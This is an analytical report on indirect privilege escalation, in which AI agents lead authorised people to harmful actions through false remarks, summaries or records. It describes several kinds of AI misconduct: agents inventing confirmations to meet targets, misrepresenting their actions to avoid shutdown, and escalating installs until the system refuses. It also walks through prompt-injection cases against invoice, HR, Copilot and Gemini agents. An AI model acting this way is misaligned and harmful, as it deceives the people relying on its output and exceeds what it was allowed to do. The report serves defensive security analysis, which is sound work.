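# Indirect privilege escalation by AI agents through the people who act on their records

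## Agents, records and the people who act on them

Indirect privilege escalation by an AI agent occurs when the agent is not allowed to take an action, such as making a payment, but causes it by giving false information to a person who is allowed to take it. This is a risk for any organisation where AI systems read and annotate records and employees make the final decisions, such as a doctor signing a prescription or a programmer approving a change to shared code. The easiest example to follow is an accounts payable department, which pays a company's suppliers.

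Suppose such a department uses an AI system, the payables assistant, to help check invoices. The assistant may read invoices and the company's records on its suppliers, and may write only in the "remarks" field on each invoice's page. It may not change the bank details the company holds for a supplier or make payments. A clerk makes the payments and may pay any invoice of up to £50,000. If an invoice gives a new account number, she may pay into that account once she is satisfied that the supplier has changed banks. She handles dozens of invoices a day and relies on what the screen shows.

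A loss can then come about in four steps.

1. An invoice for £38,400 arrives in the name of a regular supplier, with an account number that differs from the one on file. The assistant writes in the remarks field that the supplier has confirmed the new account. Nobody at the supplier has done so.
2. The remark appears on the clerk's payment screen, next to the supplier's name and address, which come from the company's own records. Earlier remarks in that place were accurate, and she has no particular reason to doubt this one.
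3. The clerk pays £38,400 into the new account. The sum is within her limit, so the payment system accepts it.
4. The log gains an entry with her name, the time, the amount and the account. Every item in it is correct. An auditor who reads it later finds a valid payment by an authorised person.

The access rules allowed the assistant to write in that field and the clerk to pay that sum. The company still lost £38,400 because of a sentence written by the assistant, which it had deliberately denied access to its money.

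### Tools, credentials and permissions

In this report, an agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. By itself, the model can only write an answer. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom distinguish agents from systems that only generate content. They say an agent also connects to other software, makes plans and can act on them without a person stepping in at each stage.

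An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call to reach something outside the model, such as a database, an email account or a form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools with descriptions, and the model writes a structured request to use one. The software then carries out the request and returns the result to the model, where it can influence what the model does next. The payables assistant might have tools to fetch an invoice, look up a supplier and add a remark, but it has no tool for paying.

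*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) divides tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. The assistant's first two tools are perception tools. The third is an action tool, although a manager describing the assistant to a colleague might well leave it out and say that the assistant only reads invoices. Stein adds that misaligned or mistaken agents with nothing beyond reasoning tools "can deceive users, but not act themselves". That is right about the agent, but it omits what a deceived user may then do, which in the payables department includes sending £50,000.

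Before any tool works, the agent has to identify itself to the other system with a credential, a secret such as a password, digital key or token. The credential establishes only the agent's identity, a step security engineers call authentication. Whether the agent may then do what it asks is called authorisation. Surapani and colleagues insist on keeping the two apart, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. The distinction matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action and the software that holds the credential may all be different parties, and the database that handles the request may receive only the credential.

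A permission, which security specialists also call a privilege, is an action that the access rules let an agent or a person perform directly. The glossary entry *privilege* from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines a privilege as a right that an authority sets out in policy or rules and that gives someone or something access to an otherwise restricted resource. In the example, the assistant has permission to write in the remarks field, and the clerk has permission to pay up to £50,000.

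Most permissions over data are either read access, which lets the holder see a record, or write access, which lets the holder add to, change or delete it. Organisations often grant too much of both. The six agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Surapani and colleagues count reads as well as writes among the requests that need authorisation, while accepting that the consequences differ. People nevertheless tend to treat read access as harmless.

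The supplier database in the payables office is a system of record, which means the company treats its contents as correct. If the database and a letter give different account numbers for a supplier, the company uses the number in the database until someone with the right permission changes it. The remarks field, which holds notes that nobody has agreed to keep correct, does not have that status. But the clerk sees both on one screen, in the same typeface, and the screen may not show her which lines are covered by the company's procedures.

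The audit log is another kind of record, a running list of who did what and when, which investigators consult after something has gone wrong. Its value depends on whether the identity in each entry points to the real cause. The six agencies describe a scenario in which it doesn't. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, and an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. Because all this happens under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs "appear legitimate" and the company is slow to notice. The entries do at least name the agent that made the payments, so an investigator knows where to start. In the payables example, the entries name the clerk, who did make the payment, and unless the system also keeps a history of the remarks field, nothing may connect the assistant to the payment.

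This differs from the usual meaning of privilege escalation in computer security. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in a reference catalogue for defenders, defines it as an adversary's attempt to gain higher-level permissions on a system or network. Typically, an intruder gets in through an ordinary account with limited permissions, then exploits a software flaw or a careless setting to obtain an administrator's rights. Defenders can look for the moment when the intruder gains these new permissions. The six agencies therefore advise organisations to log changes in identity and privilege and to audit them regularly. The advice is sound, but such audits would find nothing in the payables office, because the assistant has the same permissions after the payment as before.

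### Three ways a false remark can arise

The same false remark, that the supplier has confirmed the new account, could have any of three origins.

An outsider may have caused it through prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. A thief sends the company an invoice in the supplier's name and includes wording meant for an AI system, and the assistant does what the wording asks when it should only check the invoice. This can happen because documents and tool results enter the model's working context as text, alongside the company's instructions, and the model does not reliably keep the two apart. Surapani and colleagues point out that others can therefore try to steer an agent through any place it reads from, such as an email inbox. A test in *GreyZone* (2026) came close to the payables example. After a prompt injection in the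 note on an invoice, a banking assistant selected the wrong payee and then asked the user to confirm the payment. That run ended before any payment, so the attack had not succeeded by the test's own criterion. With a real customer, the outcome would have depended on whether the customer noticed the wrong name.

The assistant may also produce the remark in pursuit of its own task, with no outsider involved. Suppose the company judges the assistant by how many invoices it makes ready for payment each day. An invoice with an unconfirmed account number stays open and counts against it. A remark that the supplier has confirmed the number closes the item. Researchers call this specification gaming: a system meets the letter of its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a computer system's uptime, which might disable security updates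 because they require a restart. They also warn that some AI systems have strategically given false information, for instance by misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down. The payables assistant could write the remark without any such strategy, simply because doing so finishes the task and nothing in its instructions or training discourages it strongly enough.

The remark may also be a mistake. The assistant may find an email in which a company with a similar name confirms its new bank details, and attach the confirmation to the wrong invoice. Or it may have found no email at all. Language models sometimes produce plausible statements where they lack information, an error called hallucination. The six agencies trace it to training, which typically rewards output that resembles what people have rated highly and does not teach a model to recognise when it lacks information. Giving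 the agent access to the real records reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the agent may still draw on what the model learned in training. The output often does not make clear which parts came from the records and which from training.

The clerk sees the same words in all three cases and cannot tell from them which has occurred. The difference matters to the company because some defences work against only one cause of the false remark. A filter that detects hidden instructions in incoming invoices may stop the thief, but it does nothing about an assistant that confuses two suppliers with similar names. Checking the account number with the supplier would catch the false remark whatever its cause.

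### How far agents already work on business records

Large companies have begun to give agents work of this kind. According to PYMNTS's *Nestlé Hands Its Overdue Invoices to SAP’s AI Agents* (2026), the food company is turning to agents from the software firm SAP to decide which overdue invoices to chase first, draft the follow-up messages and handle disputes. Nestlé is collecting money here, not paying it as in the payables example, but staff who use an agent's ranking or draft rely on its reading of the record much as the clerk does. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026) describes an arrangement even closer to the clerk's, in which the advisory firm WTW uses agents to pass employees' choices of benefits to the 160 outside vendors that set up their cover. People keep the final approval, but how much protection it gives depends on what they look at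 before approving.

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has measured the trend towards agents that can write as well as read. He collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and used download counts to estimate how much developers use them. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These tools have no built-in way to distinguish a remarks field from any other field, so unless something else restricts it, an agent that controls a browser can type wherever the account it is using allows.

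These figures are better evidence of what agents can do than of where companies have deployed them. Some downloaded tools may never be used, and Stein cautions that the numbers may mostly reflect developers experimenting. About 90% of the downloads were for software-related tools, and roughly 1% were for office and administrative work.

Surveys of businesses show a similar pattern. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, four of the industry's top five uses of AI were back-office functions, and 79% of respondents were at least piloting process automation, though that covers AI of every type. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, but only a tenth of those using it called their use extensive. In the UK government's *AI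 Adoption Research*, 7% of the businesses that used AI had adopted agents, the lowest figure for any type of AI in the study. That share has probably risen since, but it suggests that most companies have yet to decide what an agent may write and who will read it.

In a notice of 1 May 2026 that accompanied the six agencies' guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to introduce agents in stages and to limit them to low-risk tasks. Most managers would probably consider writing remarks on invoices low-risk. Whether it is depends less on the assistant's permissions than on the clerk's permissions and how readily she makes a payment because of a remark.

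## What indirect escalation is and how it differs from direct permission abuse

The payables assistant has no permission to pay anyone, yet one sentence it writes can lead to a payment of £38,400. Researchers have studied this kind of indirect effect since the 1970s, at first between computer programs. Most of their terms also apply when a clerk acts on what the assistant writes, though some need adjusting.

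### Permission and authority

The most useful distinction is between a program's permissions and its authority, which the computer scientist Mark Miller defines in *Robust Composition* (2006). Permissions are the actions the program may perform on things it can access directly, while authority is everything it can cause, either with those permissions or through the other programs it may interact with.

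Miller's example has two programs, called Alice and Bob, and a computer's password file. Only Alice has permission to write to the file, but Bob may send Alice messages, and Alice writes whatever text Bob sends. Bob therefore has authority over the file's contents without permission to write to it. Part of that authority comes from Alice's behaviour, which does not appear in the access rules. If Alice's programmer made it check Bob's requests first, Bob would lose some of that authority, but no permissions would change.

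*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) made the same point earlier about reading. In its example, Alice sends Bob copies of a file he cannot open himself. The payables office is closer to the writing version, because the damage there comes from what the clerk enters.

Both works adapt the distinction from Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. Bishop and Snyder used the take-grant model, which represents a computer system as a diagram of users and files joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a right, such as the right to read a file or to take a right from another user. Earlier work on the model had established when a user could gain the right to read a file. Bishop and Snyder asked when a user could get hold of what was in it. If the user does so by invoking a direct right, they call the acquisition *de jure*. If the information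 reaches the user by any route, usually with someone's help, they call it *de facto*. (They also use "authority" for a direct right, which Miller would call a permission, so the two vocabularies do not mix.)

In their simplest example, Baker cannot read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox at Baker's request, and Baker reads the copy. They then add a user named Abel, who can obtain the right to read the mailbox. Charlie may believe he is sharing the file only with Baker, but Abel can get it too. Like Charlie, the clerk uses a right she actually holds, and someone she did not have in mind benefits.

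### The payables office as a graph

The same kind of diagram works for the payables office. The arrows below show only the permissions that contribute to the loss.

```
             write                   read          pay up to £50,000
assistant ----------> remarks field <------ clerk -------------------> payments
```

No arrow runs from the assistant to the payments. Bishop and Snyder give four rules for adding implied arrows, which mark where information can flow although nobody has granted a right. Their paper is mostly about reading, but they show at the end that swapping "read" and "write" throughout gives equally valid rules for writing. Two of the swapped rules are enough here:

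1. If A can write to something that B can read, A can in effect write to B. The assistant writes in the remarks field and the clerk reads it, so an implied arrow runs from the assistant to the clerk.
2. If A can write to B, and B can write to C, A can in effect write to C. The clerk enters payments, so an implied arrow runs from the assistant to the payments.

The assistant's permissions are only the arrows that the company drew. Its authority also takes in the implied ones, and so includes payment.

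The derivation depends on the strong assumption that everyone passes on whatever reaches them. Bishop and Snyder consider this prudent but accept that it may not be very realistic. They suggest counting the parties who would have to cooperate in a transfer, since a larger number would be harder to enlist. In the payables office, only the clerk would have to cooperate, but she does not follow every instruction in the remarks field. She might pay a plausible invoice from a regular supplier, but she would not pay £38,400 to a stranger because of a remark. The assistant's authority is therefore smaller than the diagram implies, and how much smaller depends on which instructions she would follow.

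Miller deals with this by estimating authority in two ways. Nobody can calculate a program's exact authority in general, because it depends on how every other program will behave. It is easy, though, to calculate an upper limit from the arrows alone, by assuming the worst about everyone. Knowledge of how some of the parties behave gives a tighter limit. In symbols, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

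exact authority ⊆ limit from arrows and known behaviour ⊆ limit from arrows alone

Both limits are safe because an action outside them cannot happen. The limit from the arrows alone is too wide to be much use in an office, because it would flag every agent whose output anybody reads. The tighter limit can take account of the clerk's habits. If she always phones the supplier before paying into a new account, a payment to an unconfirmed account is outside the assistant's authority, even though its permissions have not changed. A check of permissions alone is unsafe in Miller's terms, since it can approve an arrangement that leaves the indirect route open. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later turned these informal ideas into formal definitions for a small programming language.

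The tighter limit is less reliable when one of the parties is a person. A programmer can work out what a program will do by reading its code, but the clerk may not follow her written procedure when she is rushing to finish a stack of invoices.

### A four-part test

Having authority is not in itself a fault. The assistant has authority over payments on days when all its remarks are accurate, and the company installed it precisely so that its remarks would help the clerk decide. A definition of indirect escalation therefore has to cover what the agent wrote and what the person did about it. Under the test used here, indirect escalation has occurred if all four of these conditions hold:

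1. The action lies outside the agent's permissions.
2. A person holds the permission for it.
3. That person takes the action because of information the agent changed or produced.
4. The information is false, or the agent changed it without authorisation.

The test is this report's own synthesis. Existing definitions tend to cover one half of the pattern. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) defines privilege escalation as occurring when an agent "independently executes an action" outside its allowed set, which excludes the payment because the clerk executed it. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026), a catalogue of risks for people who test agents, lists the deception of users under agent behaviour and privilege escalation under access control, but the payables loss involves both. The security group OWASP likewise has a category for agents that exploit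 people's trust. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, concentrates on interactions between agents and states that agent-to-human interactions are not its main focus.

Some cases that look like indirect escalation fail the test, and some that look innocent pass it.

Sound advice is not indirect escalation, even when it influences a payment the assistant could not make. If the test counted such advice, it would count every useful assistant. In this case, the supplier has emailed to confirm its new account. The assistant finds the email, checks that it belongs to the right supplier and writes that the account is confirmed, and the clerk pays. This is not indirect escalation because what the assistant wrote was true and it had permission to write it.

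A change can count as indirect escalation even when it is correct. Suppose a software fault lets the assistant edit the supplier database, which it should only be able to read. It replaces an out-of-date account number with the right one, the clerk pays into the new account, and the money reaches the supplier. Nobody has lost anything, but the assistant had no authorisation to change the database. People rely on a system of record because changes to it go through an approved procedure, and here the clerk relied on a number that had not been through one.

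The assistant attaches one company's confirmation to another company's invoice, so its remark on the invoice is false. The clerk acts on the remark and makes a payment that only she could make. This case meets all four conditions, even though the assistant made an honest mistake.

An assistant can mislead a person with a summary that is accurate but selective. Suppose a supplier confirms its new bank account by email in March, then writes again in April to warn that someone is sending false letters in its name and to ask customers to phone before paying. The assistant's summary for the clerk accurately reports the March email but omits the April warning, so the clerk doesn't know to phone and pays a thief.

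Whether the omission makes the summary false depends on what the clerk was entitled to conclude from it. If the summary was meant to show whether the file supported payment, leaving out the April email made it false. A workable rule is that a summary is false if someone who had read the whole file would have acted differently on the point the summary was supposed to cover. Leaving out the supplier's change of logo would not make it false under this rule. Applying the rule takes judgement, and people will disagree about what a summary was for, particularly where nobody wrote that down. But checking only individual sentences would miss one of the easiest ways for an agent to mislead people.

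An agent can cause indirect escalation without aiming to influence anyone. For example, a maintenance agent copies old remarks into a new system and drops the dates. A three-year-old note that the supplier had confirmed its account now appears next to this week's invoice, as if it were about the account number printed there. No one designed the agent to advise the clerk who pays the invoice, and it would have copied the remarks the same way if no one read them. This still counts as indirect escalation, because the note has become false in its new place and the clerk relies on it when she pays.

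In practice, the causal condition will often be the hardest to settle. The clerk may have read the remark and also recognised the name of the person who signed the invoice. The remark did not cause the payment if she would have paid without it, but it is reasonable to say it did if it was part of what satisfied her. She may not know which is true, especially if she is asked three weeks later.

### Should the definition require intent?

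The honest mistake and the maintenance agent both count under this test. Some readers will object that neither is an escalation in the ordinary sense, because the word suggests that someone is trying to get something. MITRE's definition, for instance, is about what adversaries attempt. Without a requirement of intent, the category could fill up with clerical errors, and an organisation looking for dangerous agents would have to search through all of them. Intent also affects what to do next, because an agent that gives false information in pursuit of a goal, unlike one that confused two suppliers, may find another way to do it when a control blocks the first.

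One argument against requiring intent in the definition is that intent is hard to establish. The clerk cannot tell from the remark what caused it, and an investigator may not be able to find out afterwards either. It is also unclear what intent would mean for a language model. Reid and colleagues avoid the question. When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and they expressly do not imply intent. If the definition required intent, investigators would have to settle this disputed question before they could classify a wrong payment.

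Miller argues, without reference to AI, that checks based only on permissions can fail without malice or accident, because programs that follow good security practice pass limited access to one another. The indirect route comes from how the permissions combine and exists regardless of anyone's intent.

The arguments against requiring intent are stronger, mainly because people have to be able to apply the definition using the evidence they will have. Clerical errors are also less of a concern than they seem, because the definition excludes false remarks that nobody acts on and those that lead a person to do something the agent could have done itself. The remaining errors led to actions the organisation had reserved for people, and it would want to know about all of them. An incident report can record any evidence of intent separately. The drawback is that "escalation" will sometimes sound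 more sinister than what happened.

### The Instagram takeovers as a case of direct abuse

Direct permission abuse is easier to recognise because the agent takes the harmful action itself. The takeover of Instagram accounts through a support tool in spring 2026 is a well-documented example.

Meta, which owns Instagram, introduced an AI support assistant in March that could resolve account problems, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Instructions for misusing it began to circulate on Telegram on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, reported that intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member.

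Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska dated 5 June, says that people locked out of their accounts could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system did not check that the email address belonged to the account. Anyone who gave a different address could receive the link, set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) puts the total number of people affected at 20,225 and dates the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it. The true number of takeovers may be lower. Meta describes its count for Nebraska as an upper limit, because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners.

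Meta writes that the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate piece of code. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, blames the design, arguing that nobody should give a support bot the ability to hand over an account in one go. Meta has an obvious interest in calling the problem a bug, but the classification is the same whoever is right. In both accounts the system sent the link itself, and neither describes an employee who approved it. The case is therefore not indirect escalation, because the system could take the harmful action itself and no authorised person was misled into taking it.

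The table compares the two cases.

| | Instagram support tool (direct) | Payables assistant (indirect) |
|---|---|---|
| Credential behind the harmful action | The support system's own | The clerk's |
| Question for the access check | May this system send a reset link to this address? The right answer was no, but the check failed | May this clerk pay £38,400? The right answer is yes |
| What the log shows | A password reset through the support tool | A valid payment by the clerk |
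| Effect of revoking the agent's rights | The tool sends no more links | The assistant writes no more remarks, but the old ones stay on the screen and the clerk can still pay |
| Where prevention must sit | In the check before the system acts | At the remark, or between the remark and the payment |

The main practical difference is whether an access check can stop the escalation. Meta's check failed, but a working one would have stopped every one of these takeovers, and the company says it will repair the check before it relaunches the tool. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a case in which a check did stop an agent. The agent began installing software without authorisation after it had read routine material that contained no attack. When a step failed, it tried something that needed more privilege. It forced through an installation of 107 add-ons, which overwrote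 a registry, and then installed a system-wide package. Finally it tried a command that required administrator rights, and the operating system refused. In the payables office, the payment system's check would not stop the payment, because the clerk has the required permission.

Direct permission abuse is easier to trace in logs than indirect escalation. Meta's records tied password resets to the tool, so it could count the affected accounts in each state. To count the payments caused by false remarks, a company would have to go through all the clerk's payments, nearly all of which are fine, and work out what she had read before each one.

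Revocation worked fairly well for Meta. The company says it disabled the tool the day it identified the problem and cancelled the links the tool had already sent. The Next Web reported that more users said two days later that they had lost their accounts, though some may have been slow to notice. In the payables office, the assistant never had a payment right to revoke. Miller describes the same difficulty in a proposal to give security officers a list of every program permitted to use a resource. The list would omit any program that reaches the resource through another one. A manager who asked for a list of everyone who can make payments would get the clerk's name and have no reason to think of the assistant.

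A design by Surapani and colleagues helps show why prevention has to happen somewhere else. They separate a delegation graph, which records who has passed authority to whom, from an information graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. Software consults both graphs whenever an agent calls a tool. This covers the assistant writing its remark, and a good check at that point might examine what evidence supports the claim. It does not cover the payment, because the clerk makes that herself in a system that has no information about where her belief about the supplier came from. Unless the company adds a control at the payment step, she is the only one who can check the remark against another source.

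### Is the clerk a confused deputy?

Security engineers may call the clerk in the payables case a confused deputy. The term comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident as a nearly true story.

Tymshare had a compiler that let customers name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use and stored them in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave that name to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the customer did not.

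According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. It needed the licence to write its statistics, but it should have used only the customer's rights to write the customer's output. To fix this, he favours combining a file's name and the permission to write to it in a single object, called a capability. The customer would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have.

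Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition. Let *U* be a user, *D* a deputy and *p* a privilege. A confused deputy occurs if:

1. *p* is not among *U*'s privileges,
2. *p* is among *D*'s privileges,
3. *U* sends *D* a request, and
4. *D* exercises *p* as a consequence of the request.

Gallo allows the holders of privileges to be human, so the definition can be tested on the clerk. Here *U* is the assistant, *D* is the clerk and *p* is the right to pay. The assistant lacks this right, but the clerk has it and uses it because of what the assistant wrote. The only doubt is whether a remark counts as a request. "The supplier has confirmed the new account" does not ask for anything, but Gallo defines a request broadly, as a message that may carry content, so the clerk fits the definition on a generous reading.

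But the clerk does not fit Hardy's explanation of what goes wrong. The compiler mixed up two sources of authority. The clerk has only one, her job, and she uses it for its proper purpose of paying suppliers. She knows whose authority she is acting on and would still pay the thief, because she is mistaken about where the supplier banks. Attaching a permission to the name of each account would not correct this mistake, because she already has permission to pay into the thief's account.

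Gallo's proposed remedy runs into the same problem. It requires each step in a chain of actions to carry no more authority than the step before it, so the authority at the end of the chain, *C*ₙ, cannot exceed the authority at the start, *C*₀ (*C*ₙ ⊆ *C*₀). The result for the payables office depends on where the chain begins. In Gallo's model, someone who forms an intention within their own privileges starts a new chain. The clerk decides to pay, so the chain begins with her, *C*₀ includes payment, and the payment is valid. If the chain instead begins with the assistant, *C*₀ excludes payment and the model blocks the transfer, but it also blocks every payment the clerk makes after reading an accurate remark. Neither starting point separates the false remark from the true ones, because the model does not track whether a remark is true.

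"Confused deputy" therefore fairly describes the outcome, in which one party's permission serves another that lacks it, but it is a poor guide to the remedy. The clerk is better described as misinformed, and a way to check whether the remark is true would help her.

There can still be a real confused deputy one step earlier, when the assistant writes the record. A thief who hides instructions in an invoice has no permission to write in the remarks field, but the assistant does, and it writes there because of what the thief sent. This matches both Hardy's explanation and Gallo's definition, and Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection in general as a variety of the confused deputy. In this case, the company needs one defence against the assistant being confused and another against the clerk being misinformed.

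### How prompt injection and social engineering differ

People often confuse indirect escalation with prompt injection, one of its possible causes, partly because one form of prompt injection is also called "indirect". *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines *indirect prompt injection* as a case where an agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In *direct prompt injection*, an authorised user's input conflicts with the task set by higher-ranking instructions, such as the operator's. "Indirect" refers here to how the instruction reaches the agent, whereas in "indirect escalation" it refers to how the agent's output leads to the forbidden action.

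Prompt injection and indirect escalation can each happen without the other. An injected instruction may lead an agent to delete files with its own credentials, which is direct abuse. An assistant that confuses two suppliers may cause indirect escalation without any injection. The Instagram case may have involved neither. Willison doubts that it counts as prompt injection, since the attackers only had to ask the bot to do something it was able to do.

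Social engineering means manipulating people into doing something or giving something away, often by pretending to be someone they trust. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* warns that agents can do this to their users, especially when the agents have a goal and a profile of the person. If an agent messaged the clerk in her manager's name and told her to pay at once, that would be social engineering, and it would also pass the four-part test because the agent gave her false information. But social engineering doesn't have to involve a record or a lie. An agent could wear the clerk down with urgent, accurate reminders until she skipped a step.

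Indirect escalation does not need manipulation either. The payables assistant fills in a field that the clerk reads as part of her job, and it never addresses her or asks her for anything. Companies commonly train staff to be wary of unusual requests, unfamiliar senders and pressure to hurry. The remark on the £38,400 invoice has none of these warning signs, so a clerk who had learned them all would have no reason to question it.

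## How an agent with read access can change what people read

Suppose the company responds to the £38,400 loss by removing the payables assistant's permission to write remarks, so that it can only read invoices and supplier records. A manager might reasonably conclude that the assistant can no longer cause a wrong payment, because it can no longer alter anything. If the access really is read-only, the manager is right that the assistant can't change the account number in the supplier database.

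The clerk may still see a wrong number when the agent's access is read-only. "Read-only" describes one agent's access to one store of information, and her decision may depend on other agents or stores. A tool connected to the agent may be able to write to the database. The agent may be unable to edit the database but able to add notes beside it. The clerk may read the agent's summary and never open the database. The agent may pass its task to another agent that has write access, or give her an answer based on a false entry in its own memory. A company can close one of these five routes and leave the other four open.

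### Read-only in name

An agent's abilities depend on the functions its tools offer and the credential those tools use. A tool for looking up suppliers may come in a package that can also add and edit them. If the company connects the whole package with a credential that allows edits, the database will accept an edit from the agent even if the agent was told only to look up suppliers, because that instruction is just text in the model's context.

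ServiceNow, which sells software for handling staff and IT requests, found an arrangement of this kind in a security test. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, reports that in 2025 the company's own team tested an agent built for routine human resources requests and used prompt injection to get it to change employees' salaries. The agent could call a function that changed entries in the compensation database. The company did not intend the agent to use this function but had no control in place to stop it. Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, disclosed the test in an interview with Analytics India Magazine and blamed the agent's permissions, not the model.

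By Cross's fuller account, the agent in the test had a write function from the start, so the test is a case of direct permission abuse. An agent with only read access would have had no function to call, however persuasive the injected text. Cross's summary, that an agent with read access to salary records "can be manipulated into writing them", makes it sound as if read access turned into write access.

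Indirect escalation could have followed if a payroll officer had later paid wages from the altered figures. She would have made a payment the agent could not make, because of information it had changed without authorisation. Cross does not describe such a payment, and does not say how many salaries the agent changed or whether they belonged to real employees. ServiceNow sells a product for controlling what agents can access, so it has some commercial interest in blaming permissions. The explanation is still plausible, because the agent could not have changed the salaries without the write function.

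A read-only label that is accurate when a company approves an agent can also become wrong later. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. They add that a tool's vendor can change what the tool does, so an agent can gain abilities without any change to its code. In the payables office, an update to the lookup tool could add an "edit supplier" function while the company's list of agents still describes the assistant as read-only.

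If the assistant then replaced the account number in the supplier database, the clerk would be worse off than she was with the false remark. The number on the invoice would match the one on file, so she would no longer have a discrepancy to query.

### Notes, tickets and drafts

Companies usually protect information according to its formal status. Changing a supplier's bank details might need two people, while adding a note needs no approval. But the formal record often leaves out facts that a decision depends on, such as whether anyone phoned the supplier, so staff put them in the notes. A clerk may therefore decide whether to pay based on the least protected field on the screen.

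The same thing can happen wherever people treat informal text as evidence. An IT helpdesk agent might not be allowed to give a new employee access to the payroll folder, but be able to update the ticket that tracks the request. If it writes that the employee's manager has approved the request, an administrator may grant access. In a hospital, an agent that isn't allowed to prescribe can draft a prescription from a patient's notes. If a doctor signs a draft with the wrong dose, it becomes the patient's prescription. An agent can also use public forms and proposed changes to shared code to put information in front of people who can act on it.

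A false note can also end up in the system of record without the agent editing that system. After paying the £38,400 invoice, the clerk might update the supplier database with the new account number so that the next invoice goes through faster. The database's change history would show her name. A month later, another invoice with the same false number would match the database, and a second clerk could pay it without reading any remark.

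A company could tell its clerks never to treat remarks as evidence. This rule would block this route if clerks followed it, but it would also remove most of the reason for having an assistant that writes remarks.

### An intact record and a false summary

An agent can mislead people without writing to any company record. To be useful, it has to produce some output, such as a summary, extract or report, and people read that output in place of the record. If the payables assistant reads the correct bank details but gives the clerk different ones, she pays the wrong account even though the database is unchanged.

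Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the AI security company Zenity, demonstrated something very close to this at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. His target was Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and documents and answer questions about them. *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes how an outsider, without needing to break into anyone's email, sends an employee a message that presents the outsider's bank details as those of a trusted company. When the employee later asks Copilot for that company's bank details, Copilot can return the false ones, and the employee may pay the outsider.

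TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024) reports a version in which the email also carried instructions that made Copilot replace one set of bank details with another. A filter that removes instructions from incoming email might stop this version, but it would do less against an email that only states a false account number, because there is no instruction to remove. According to TechTarget, the employee did not need to have opened the email, since Copilot retrieved messages by default. She might therefore have had no reason to connect Copilot's answer with a message from a stranger.

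Nobody lost money in the demonstration. Lazzaro describes it as a proof of concept, not evidence that criminals were using the method. Zenity sells protection against such attacks. The demonstration showed that an email could make Copilot give a false answer in 2024, but not how many employees would have paid. Microsoft told Wired that it was working with Bargury to address the problems, without naming a specific fix. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, which covers another Copilot flaw from that year, reports that its attacks had stopped working, but that Microsoft didn't reply when the researcher asked how it had fixed the flaw. It adds that prompt injection was still possible.

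*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw in Google's Gemini that was reported to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses in AI systems. An email contained ordinary text and instructions to Gemini that the user could not see. If the user asked Gemini to summarise the email, the summary ended with a false warning that the user's password had been stolen and a phone number to call. The warning appeared to come from Google, so a user might trust it more than the same words in a stranger's email.

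In this case, a careful reader could have checked the summary against the original email and found no warning there, which would have been a clue that something was wrong. But people ask for a summary to avoid reading the original, and a reader might take the warning for a notice that Google had added.

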